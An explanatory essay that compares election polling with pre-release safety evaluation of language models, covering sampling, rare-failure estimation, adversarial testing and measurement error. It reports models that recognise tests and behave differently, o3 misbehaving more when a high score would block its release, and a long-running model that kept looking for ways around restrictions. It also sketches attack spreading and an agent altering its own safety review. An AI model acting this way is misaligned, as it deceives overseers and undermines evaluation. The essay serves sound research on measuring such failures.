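| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to a formal comparison. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome:

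score = −[ K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p) ] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K the number of failures among N real replies. A lower score is better. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the 20 categories. To see whether chance could explain the result, they recalculated that average for every possible way of reversing the sign of each category's difference, about a million combinations. In 66% of them, the simulation did at least as well as it actually had (p = 0.66). The test therefore gave no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

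The result depends heavily on a few common failures. Fabricated facts counted most against the simulation, and without that category the average would have favoured it. An earlier version of the analysis gave a p of 0.20 because the researchers had mistakenly entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9. Similarly, in a state where nobody has changed their mind since the last election, a poll with an error of 3 points is less accurate than that election's result.

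Before a release, a developer knows which rates the simulation predicts will change, but not which ones actually will. In the published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in eight categories, and it was more accurate than a forecast of no change in only four of them. In three of the others (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), it forecast a large fall and the rate rose. A large forecast change was therefore weak evidence of a real one. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted jump is real or comes from the simulation.

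Comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, as OpenAI now does, can remove some of these false alarms. The harassment forecast of 36.5 looked like a fall of about a third from GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0. But a simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6, so the method was understating harassment for both models. Comparing the simulations would have predicted almost no change, which is much closer to the actual rise of 13%. This works only when the simulation distorts both models' behaviour by about the same factor, which may not be the case if the new model uses tools much more than the old one.

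### How recent the conversations should be

The GPT-5.2 conversations in the forecast ran from December 11 to January 31. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates from March 12 to 26, so even the newest prompt was almost six weeks old when measurement began. They used a long period to cover more kinds of use and reduce the influence of any one season, but later analysis suggested that more recent conversations would have been better.

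For that analysis, Williams and colleagues compared failure rates from week to week. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. Changing the model mattered more only in the quarter of categories with the largest variation. Some of the weekly variation comes from OpenAI's changes to a model's standing instructions and other settings after release, not from users.

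Evaluators who rely on old prompts risk repeating the mistake pollsters made in 1948, when they stopped interviewing weeks before the election. A developer with a large product can get recent prompts more easily, drawing hundreds of thousands from the past week alone. The main danger is that the week is unusual, such as the one before a tax deadline. Old prompts are still useful, since even the two- to three-year-old WildChat conversations gave helpful, if rougher, estimates.

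A reasonable compromise is to draw equal samples from each of the last four full weeks and estimate the failure rate separately for each week. If the estimates are 12, 15, 19 and 22 per 100,000, their average of 17 probably underestimates next month's rate. A developer who pools the weeks would not see the trend, and the margin of error would not reflect it.

### New products, longer tasks and new users

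GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same chat product, so they probably had many of the same users. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They add that new applications, outside tools, world events and changes to privacy rules might also make old conversations unrepresentative.

Longer tasks have already caused this problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a small group at OpenAI began using it, it failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added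 monitoring before restoring limited use.

Logs from the earlier models would contain few examples of what happens after such a restriction, because the sessions usually ended there. More generally, much of what an agent responds to is its own earlier actions and their results, so a new model can face new situations even if users make the same requests.

Longer tasks also raise the risk per task. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure at each step, a 20-step task fails 0.2% of the time. For 500 steps, the figure is

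1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 = 4.9%

A simulation that regenerates one step at a time would give the same failure rate per step for both. If the risk per step also rises late in a task, the developer can't learn this from a log of short tasks. OpenAI concludes that evaluations should match both the mix and the length of real tasks.

The log contains no new users, just as a record of past votes contains no new voters, whose preferences the polls may have misjudged in 2020. A developer that offers its chatbot to schools for the first time has no conversations with their pupils to replay. It may have some with other teenagers, but they chose the product themselves and may use it differently.

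Little published evidence shows how much a major new product changes the mix of prompts. Even within one company, the mix can shift noticeably in a few months. In simulated coding sessions for GPT-6 Astra, models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored more often than in OpenAI's earlier measurement for GPT-5.6. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the underlying conversations had changed.

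### Several futures instead of one

Pollsters' methods for predicting individual turnout don't transfer well to predicting use of a new model. A pollster can fit a model to official records of each person's voting in several elections, but a developer has only a few releases to learn from, and each user may send anywhere from no prompts to thousands. A model fitted to past use would also give too little weight to newcomers, much as turnout models based on voting history seem to have done in 2026.

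What does transfer is the practice of calculating a result for more than one possible electorate. In the 2026 example, the same preferences gave the Democrats a lead of 8.2 or 14.0 points, depending on which past voters returned. A developer can do the same with an imaginary product on which the model fails on 10 per 100,000 chats, 200 per 100,000 short agent tasks and 1,000 per 100,000 long ones:

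| Scenario | Chats | Short tasks | Long tasks | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use stays the same | 80% | 19% | 1% | 56 |
| Agent use doubles | 60% | 38% | 2% | 102 |
| Long tasks become popular | 70% | 20% | 10% | 147 |

The developer would report a range of 56 to 147 and the assumptions behind it. The range is not a 95% margin of error, because nobody knows how likely each scenario is. Each estimate also has its own sampling and environment error.

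The scenarios also show that more testing would help most on long tasks. If the true rate for long tasks is 3,000 per 100,000 instead of 1,000, the first estimate rises only from 56 to 76, but the last rises from 147 to 347. The developer should therefore test long tasks much more heavily than their current 1% share would suggest.

The developer can choose realistic scenarios by looking at how use changed after earlier releases and at early use of the new model. It also knows its own plans, such as a price cut or a new tool. A pollster rarely has such direct information about what will change turnout.

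After release, the developer has another advantage over a pollster, who has to wait for the election to learn who votes. The developer can count chats and agent tasks within days, before grading any replies. It can also decide in advance how to respond if use changes. In this example, each percentage point of use that moves from chats to long tasks adds about 10 failures per 100,000. If the developer will accept no more than 100 per 100,000, it should be ready to restrict long tasks or improve the model once long tasks exceed about 5% of use.

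## How can a sample measure failures that are rare or severe?

A poll needs about 1,000 respondents to estimate a party's share to within 3 points when that share is near 50%. A sample that size is far too small to measure a rare failure. If a model fails once in 100,000 replies, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no failures.

### Counting failures instead of replies

When the failure rate p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the margin of error for a proportion shrinks to 1.96 × √(p / n). Dividing by p gives the margin relative to the rate itself:

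relative margin = 1.96 / √(n × p)

Here n × p is the expected number of failures in the sample. The relative precision depends only on that number. Estimating a failure rate to within 50% of its value takes (1.96 / 0.5)² ≈ 15 failures, and estimating it to within 10% takes 384.

| True failure rate | Replies needed for ±50% | Replies needed for ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 384,000 |
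| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 million | 38 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 154 million | 3.8 billion |

Often the sample contains no failures, and the formula then gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. The evaluator can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance of n replies without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

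n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 100,000 replies contain no failures, we can rule out only rates above about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to calculate that a failure must occur at a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 WildChat conversations.

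The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000.

New kinds of failure are harder to rule out than known ones because nobody knows in advance what to count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that the audit could rule out only rates above 2.86 per 100,000. If a known failure never appeared in a sample of that size, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000.

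### Small rates and large numbers of users

Failures below these limits can still be numerous. On a service that answers a billion prompts a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 means 30,000 failures a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give a smaller example of a model that answers a million queries a day and replies harmfully to one in a million. That averages one harmful reply a day, and the chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

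Deployment simulation can miss rare failures, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The developer would need to simulate 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%. A service with 100 million conversations a day handles 30 million in about seven hours.

### Oversampling the risky prompts

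Pollsters face a milder version of this problem when they want to study a small group. If a religious minority makes up 5% of adults, a poll of 1,000 adults reaches about 50 of its members, and the margin of error for them is ±14 points. The pollster can instead interview 500 members and 950 other people, which narrows the margin for the minority to ±4.4 points. To calculate results for all adults, the pollster then gives each member a tenth of the weight of a non-member.

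An evaluator can oversample in the same way if a classifier can pick out risky prompts. Imagine a log of 100 million prompts, on which a new model would fail 1,000 times, or once in 100,000. The classifier flags 1 million prompts, and 900 of the failures are among them. The failure rate is therefore 90 per 100,000 in the flagged stratum and about 0.1 per 100,000 in the rest:

overall rate = 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 1.0 per 100,000

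With a budget of 200,000 replies, the evaluator could divide them in several ways:

| Design | Flagged prompts | Unflagged prompts | Expected failures | Margin per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,000 | 198,000 | 2 | ±1.39 |
| Equal split | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90 | ±0.64 |
| Neyman's best split | 46,000 | 154,000 | 42 | ±0.57 |

The equal split is as precise as a random sample of more than 900,000 prompts. Neyman's rule allocates three-quarters of the budget to the unflagged prompts, even though they produce almost no failures. They make up 99% of the log, so any failure found there gets a very large weight in the estimate, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from them.

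A poor classifier makes this worse. Suppose it flags only 300 of the 1,000 failures and leaves 700 among the other 99 million prompts. With an equal split, the evaluator finds about 30 failures in the flagged stratum, which contribute 0.3 per 100,000 to the estimate. The rest depends on luck:

| Failures found among 100,000 unflagged prompts | Chance | Estimated overall rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
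| 0 | 49% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 35% | 1.3 |
| 2 or more | 16% | 2.3 or more |

The true rate is 1.0. The estimates would average 1.0 over many repetitions, but a developer runs the evaluation once, and the most likely result is 70% too low. The usual formula would give that result a margin of error of only ±0.1. Applying the rule of three to the unflagged stratum reflects the uncertainty better. Zero failures in 100,000 is still consistent with a rate of up to 3 per 100,000 in that stratum, and so with an overall rate of up to about 3.3.

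A classifier trained on past failures tends to flag prompts like those that caused them, so new kinds of failure are especially likely to be in the unflagged stratum. An evaluator who skips that stratum to save money has no data on the failures in it.

### LASER and other ways to choose prompts

OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is a method for finding risky prompts. It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a logistic classifier turns those numbers into a probability. The name suggests a cycle in which a fast classifier searches a large log, a slower reasoning model labels the results, and the new labels improve the classifier.

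*Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, describes a similar cycle in which a person does the labelling. The researchers wanted to identify several rare types of attack among more than 270,000 prompts. They labelled a few random prompts, trained a logistic classifier on the embeddings, and then repeatedly labelled whichever prompt the classifier was least sure about. Between 100 and 200 labels per type were enough to train the classifiers.

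Prompts chosen this way are good for training a classifier but not for estimating a failure rate. To estimate the rate, the evaluator should use the finished classifier to sort the log into strata and then sample at random within each one. OpenAI's one-sentence description of LASER doesn't make clear whether it includes this step, so the description is better evidence of a method for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur.

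### Rare replies to a single prompt

So far each prompt has received one reply, but a model that answers a prompt safely once may fail on the thousandth attempt. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

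Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model by shifting its internal activations toward harmful replies. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted the results back to the original:

estimate = (1 / k) × Σ h × (original model's probability / unsafe version's probability)

The sum runs over k replies, h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, and the ratio is the original model's probability of writing that exact reply divided by the unsafe version's. This method is called importance sampling, and it is similar to oversampling groups of people in a poll. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would probably have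 included no harmful ones.

In their tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Its weakness resembles the problem with the unflagged stratum. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the sample will usually miss those failures, and any that do appear will get a huge weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by seeking an unsafe version that makes every kind of harmful reply more likely by a similar factor.

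Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also used a less safe variant, but extrapolated instead of reweighting. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At each word, they blended the two models' scores for the possible next words:

blended score = α × original + (1 − α) × unsafe variant

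The blend is the unsafe variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The researchers measured how often it complied with a harmful request at values of α where compliance was common, but below 50%. The logarithm of that rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

For example, suppose the blend complies 40% of the time at α = 0.3, 10% at 0.4 and 2.5% at 0.5. The rate falls by a factor of four at each step. Continuing that trend for five more steps, to α = 1, gives an estimate of 2.4 per 100,000 for the original model. The estimate is sensitive to the line's slope. If the rate fell by a factor of five at each of those last steps, the estimate would be 0.8 per 100,000.

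To check their method, Pernice and Aranguri sampled 100,000 replies from the original model to each of 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Among requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, they tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the test mainly measures whether the method ranks the requests correctly, so it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. They also warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

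Both methods need a second model and access to the original's internal calculations, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. It pauses partly written replies and uses more of the budget on those that look likely to end in a failure, but it still needs access to the model's internal signals.

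None of this helps when the prompt itself is rare. If only one prompt in 10 million causes a certain failure, an evaluator can sample replies to the other prompts forever without finding it. In 2024 work summarised in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, researchers at the Alignment Research Center oversampled inputs likely to produce a chosen word, then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. The words had probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. This worked much better than plain sampling, but the tests used tiny models and random strings of text, which are very unlike real conversations.

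### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to try to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment would be to produce a harmful reply. They measured each test prompt's probability p of producing a harmful reply, even if it had not yet produced one. They took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fitted a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of each prompt's rank. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for many distributions.

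An invented example with 1,000 test prompts shows how the forecast works. Here −ln p falls by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Prompt | −ln p | Probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth worst of 1,000, measured | 12 | 0.0006% |
| Worst of 1,000, measured | 9 | 0.012% |
| Worst of 10,000, forecast | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| Worst of 100,000, forecast | 5.06 | 0.63% |

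Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written prompts for each. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold.

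The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate usually only wastes time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that accounts for this difference and can also handle estimates of zero.

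Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. More importantly, Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and did not study changes in what users ask or attackers who adjust their prompts to the model.

### Attackers and catastrophes

Attackers in effect search for failures that an AI evaluation's sample missed, which voters don't do to polls. They can send unusual prompts and keep trying after a refusal. If a prompt succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, sending it 3,000 times gives a 95% chance of at least one success, by the rule of three.

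Rewording a request can also change the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, and the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated chance of replying harmfully from about 1 in a million to 19%.

A successful attack can also spread. Suppose a trick works half the time and appears in one prompt in 10 million when the developer draws its sample. It causes 0.005 failures per 100,000 prompts. If someone posts the trick online and its use rises to one prompt in 10,000 within a week, the rate becomes 5 per 100,000. The developer's estimate would then be too low by a factor of a thousand, even if the sample was perfectly representative when it was drawn.

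Severity creates a separate problem, because a failure rate counts every failure equally. For example, model A might invent a harmless detail in 100 of every 100,000 replies and never do anything worse. Model B might do so in only 20 of every 100,000, but give someone working instructions for a biological weapon once in 100 million replies. Model B would have a far lower failure rate, but on a service with a billion replies a day, it would give out those instructions ten times a day.

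An evaluator could weight failures by their harm. Model B then comes out worse if one set of weapon instructions counts as more harmful than 80,000 invented details, and better if it counts as less harmful. Sampling can't settle how the two harms compare. Even with an agreed weight, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million replies without a failure. A low average is also the wrong standard for harms that a developer would not accept even once.

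### Searching for failures

Developers have good reason to search for a model's weaknesses before attackers do. Adversarial testers try to make the model fail by any means a real attacker might use, and the developer can then fix each weakness they find or restrict the model. OpenAI built tests from the failures of its long-running model and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Williams and colleagues also regard traditional evaluations as crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe risks.

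Failure rates from such tests can't be read as prevalence, as the Challenging Prompts showed, but that is no reason to stop running the tests. GPT-5.4's failure rate on that set was about 1,200 times its real rate for violence but only about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would turn test rates into real ones.

A more serious weakness is that an unsuccessful search proves little. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attacks aren't a random sample of all possible attacks. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can be aimed at the wrong place and miss a failure, or can turn up one so contrived that it would never occur in practice. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, adds that some failures emerge only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Developers therefore need random samples even when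 they have excellent adversarial testers.

### Reporting both results

A developer can report the two kinds of evidence side by side without combining them into one score. For an imaginary model, the report might include these results:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model help with violence in ordinary use? | 700,000 randomly drawn prompts | 112 failures, or 16 per 100,000 (95% range 13 to 19) |
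| How often does it give instructions for a biological weapon in ordinary use? | The same 700,000 prompts | No failures, so the rate is probably below 0.43 per 100,000 |
| Can a determined attacker obtain those instructions? | Ten specialists, with 40 hours each | Two succeeded, after 11 and 29 hours |

Although 700,000 ordinary prompts produced no weapon instructions, the limit of 0.43 per 100,000 still allows 4,300 cases in a billion prompts. The specialists have also shown that a capable person can get the instructions in a day or two of work. The developer should not turn the specialists' results into a failure rate of 20%, because real users are not a random sample of weapons specialists.

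The report also has to state what the testers knew, what tools and access they had, and how many attempts they made, so that others can interpret the adversarial result. The effort needed to cause a failure is often more informative than the percentage of attempts that succeed. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) formalises one version of this idea by predicting a minimum number of attempts before a given prompt produces an unsafe reply. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1 / p of them on average, so a prompt that produces an unsafe reply once in 10,000 times takes an automated attacker about 10,000 attempts.

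The developer also needs different release rules for the two results. For violence in ordinary use, it could set a maximum rate, such as 20 per 100,000, and compare it with the upper end of the range. For weapon instructions, it could require the model and its safeguards to withstand a stated amount of expert effort. If any attempt succeeds, it could delay release until it has fixed the weakness and the specialists have tried again.

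## Does behaviour recorded in a test match behaviour outside it?

A poll can be wrong even if its sample is random and everyone in it takes part, because people's answers may not match what they do. Suppose a race is tied and one in 20 of candidate A's supporters claims to back candidate B. The poll would show 47.5% for A and 52.5% for B, a 5-point error in the margin. Interviewing more people would not reduce the error, and weighting could not remove it because the pollster doesn't know which answers are false.

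A mismatch between recorded and actual behaviour is measurement error, and it need not involve lying. Pasek and colleagues point out that some people misreport their current intentions, while others sincerely fail to predict what they will do. In a safety evaluation, the model may behave differently because it recognises the test, or the grader may label its behaviour wrongly.

### The hidden-supporter hypothesis

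After the 2016 US election, many people suspected that some of Donald Trump's supporters had been too embarrassed to tell pollsters that they backed him. Analysts had similarly attributed some British polling misses to "shy Tories" who did not admit to voting Conservative.

The idea is plausible because interviewers do affect some answers. Pew Research Center's *Are Telephone Polls Understating Support for Trump?* describes a 2015 experiment in which answers to 60 questions differed by an average of about 5 percentage points between phone and web. People on low incomes were much less likely to tell an interviewer that they had trouble paying for food than to report it online.

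If Trump's supporters were hiding their choice from interviewers, polls with live interviewers should have underestimated Trump more than online polls did. Kennedy and colleagues compared polls from the last 13 days of the 2016 campaign and found no such pattern. These are the average errors on the margin, with a plus sign where the polls were too favourable to Hillary Clinton:

| How people answered | Battleground-state polls | National polls |
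|---|---|---|
| Live interviewer | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Automated calls and online | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| Online only | +3.2 | +1.1 |

Online polls did worse than live interviews, but the two kinds of poll also find and weight their respondents differently, so the interview method may not explain the difference in accuracy. An experiment that randomly assigns people to phone or web avoids this problem.

The polling firm Morning Consult ran several experiments comparing online and phone answers. In December 2015, Trump did about 6 points better online than by phone among Republicans choosing their nominee. *How We Conducted Our 'Shy Trumper' Study* (2016) describes the firm's next experiment, run just before the general election. The firm recruited 2,075 likely voters online and randomly chose which of them would finish the survey by phone with a live interviewer. Clinton led by 5 points by phone and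 3 online, a difference that chance could easily explain. But even with groups of equal size, an experiment this small can reliably detect only much larger differences, so it could not rule out a small effect. Trump did significantly better online among well-educated and higher-income voters.

A similar experiment in September 2020, with more than 2,400 likely voters, also found no large effect overall, according to BloombergQuint's *Higher Earners Are More Likely to Be Shy Trump Voters*. In households earning less than $35,000, the effect was reversed, with 39% supporting Trump by phone and 33% online.

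Pew Research Center tried the same approach in early 2017, asking members of its panel 27 questions either by phone or online. Answers to the four questions directly about Trump did not differ significantly between the two groups, but support for the conservative position on undocumented immigrants was 8 points higher online. This is only indirect evidence about the election, since Trump was already president and the survey did not focus on voting.

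### Counting answers without asking for them

People might also hide their views from an online survey. *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?* (Coppock, 2017) used a method that lets people reveal support for a candidate without admitting it. In September 2016, 5,290 American adults first said directly whom they would vote for. Later in the survey, half of them saw a list of three policies, such as a ban on assault weapons, and reported only how many they would vote for. The other half saw the same list with a vote for Trump added.

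Respondents were randomly assigned to the lists, so the difference between the average counts estimates the share who would vote for Trump. The averages were 1.548 and 1.843, which gives about 29.6% after rounding. When asked directly, 32.5% had said they would vote for Trump, so the list revealed no hidden support.

The estimate is imprecise, though. The difference between the two methods has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with hidden support of nearly 4 points. The method also failed one of its own checks. Among people who openly said they backed Trump, the list should have put his support at about 100%, but it gave 85.7%. Some people were evidently miscounting or answering inconsistently. The experiment is useful evidence against a large hidden vote but can't rule out a small one.

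### Senate races and second interviews

Someone embarrassed to support Trump has less reason to hide support for an ordinary Republican Senate candidate. Kennedy and colleagues therefore looked at 24 live-interviewer polls from 2016 that asked about both the presidential and Senate races. Trump beat the polls by 1.4 points on average, and the Republican Senate candidates beat them by 1.3.

In 2020, the polls underestimated Republican candidates for senator and governor by more than they underestimated Trump. Clinton and colleagues often found a larger error in the Senate race than in the presidential race in the same state. Voters who pretended to support Joe Biden might have kept up the pretence when asked about the Senate, but that would not make the Senate error larger than the presidential one.

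The 2020 comparison of survey methods gave less clear results. The average error in Biden's favour ranged from 2.4 points for polls that combined phone and online interviews to 6.0 for live interviews with randomly dialled numbers. The gap is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but one pollster conducted nearly half of the phone-and-online polls, so it may reflect that firm's weighting.

The best evidence for hidden support for Trump comes from voters Pew interviewed both before and after the 2016 election. Of 1,254 voters, 11% reported a different choice the second time, which is about normal. But that 11% favoured Trump by 16 points, more than twice the largest such gap in the previous four elections. Among all 1,254 voters, Clinton's lead fell from 6 points to 4.

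Some of the Trump voters whose answers had changed may have hidden their support until he won. Others may have decided late, and the interviews don't show which voters did which. The largest group of these voters had previously named Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate, and about a third had been undecided or had refused to answer.

The Trafalgar Group acted on the hypothesis in 2016 by asking people how their neighbours would vote as well as how they would vote themselves. It was the only firm to predict Trump's wins in both Michigan and Pennsylvania, but it overestimated Trump in all six battleground states it polled. Trafalgar also included registered voters who had not voted for years, whom other pollsters usually leave out, so the question about neighbours may not explain its correct predictions.

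The USC Schaeffer Center found that people's reported comfort with disclosing their choice in 2016 was consistent with a hidden vote, and Good Authority's *Why did the polls undercount Trump voters?* notes that later studies have challenged AAPOR's conclusion. Hidden votes quite possibly had a small effect among some groups. But AAPOR's reviewers found little sign that they caused the large errors, and for 2020 considered differences in who took part in the polls a more likely explanation.

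### Models that recognise a test

Evidence that testing affects AI models' behaviour is more direct, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. During safety tests, OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote "This looks like a test of alignment", meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI reports that recognising a test changed how often o3 misbehaved, and cites a similar finding for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

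OpenAI traced o3's habit of writing that it was being tested to training meant to improve its general abilities, which came before any safety training. Over part of that training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 did this rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

A simple calculation shows how recognition can distort an estimate. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of test runs and almost never in real use. It misbehaves 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 5% of the time otherwise. The test gives

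0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

while the rate in real use is about 5%. The evaluator could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but some suspicious runs may contain no such mention. If half of them don't, the remaining runs still give only 3.3%.

A test can also record worse behaviour than a model would show outside it. A model may recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will score well by following every instruction, including harmful ones. OpenAI found no consistent relationship between reasoning about tests and good behaviour. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would block its release. From the end of general training to the finished model, the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, on falsifying records, both shares fell sharply. OpenAI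 does not yet know whether o3 stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

### Awareness in real and replayed conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared awareness in GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations, in simulated ones and in traditional tests. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the whole conversation and asked whether it was a test. They also had monitoring models search the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an evaluation, and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it:

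| Source of the conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

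Scheming here means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developers' wishes. The model that classified the conversations relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It also misclassified some real conversations as tests, mainly when users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

The 26.8% for scheming tests mostly reflects one of the 15 tests in that group, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and nearly all the mentions of an evaluation. In eight of the other tests, the model never mentioned being evaluated, although the separate copy recognised almost every run as a test. The absence of a comment is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

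Awareness of being tested also seems to affect the model's decisions more in the traditional tests than in real use. A monitoring model rated from 0 to 100 how much reasoning about grading or oversight had influenced those decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the tests for cheating and 0.08 in real use. They are based on reading the model's reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only what the model believes about the test.

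Replayed conversations match real use well because real people wrote the prompts for their own purposes. Mentions of an evaluation were still about two and a half times as common in real use as in the simulation. With roughly 300,000 conversations on each side, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very small compared with the gap between either of them and the scheming tests.

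### What realistic prompts leave open

For a test to estimate a model's failure rate accurately, the model must be as suspicious in the test as in real use, but it can be suspicious in both. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of conversations in both settings, and fails 0.1% of the time when suspicious and 1% otherwise. The failure rate is then 0.19% in both. If users' habits or the product change so that the model is suspicious in only half of real conversations, its failure rate in real use rises to 0.55%. The original estimate was correct for the earlier conditions, but it depended on a rate of suspicion that nobody had measured.

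A model might also behave differently only in situations that never arise in ordinary conversations. For example, an agent might discover that it can change the rules of its own safety review. If nothing like this appears in the log, evaluators cannot learn how the agent would react by replaying more of it. They have to invent the situation, and a model is far more likely to recognise an invented situation as a test. Measurement error may therefore be largest for the failures that developers most want to rule out.

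### When the grader is wrong

A grader can seem very accurate and still be useless for measuring a rare failure. Suppose a model fails in 0.01% of replies. The grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless replies. In a million replies, it produces these results:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless replies | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,090 |

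The measured rate is 0.109%, about 11 times the true one, and only one flag in 12 is correct.

False flags also hide improvement. If the true rate halves to 0.005% in the next model, the measured rate falls only from 0.109% to 0.1045%, about 4%.

The evaluator could try subtracting the false flags, but this requires a very precise estimate of how common they are. If people checked the grader's work on 20,000 harmless replies and found 20 false flags, the margin of error on the false-positive rate would be ±0.044 percentage points, more than four times the true failure rate.

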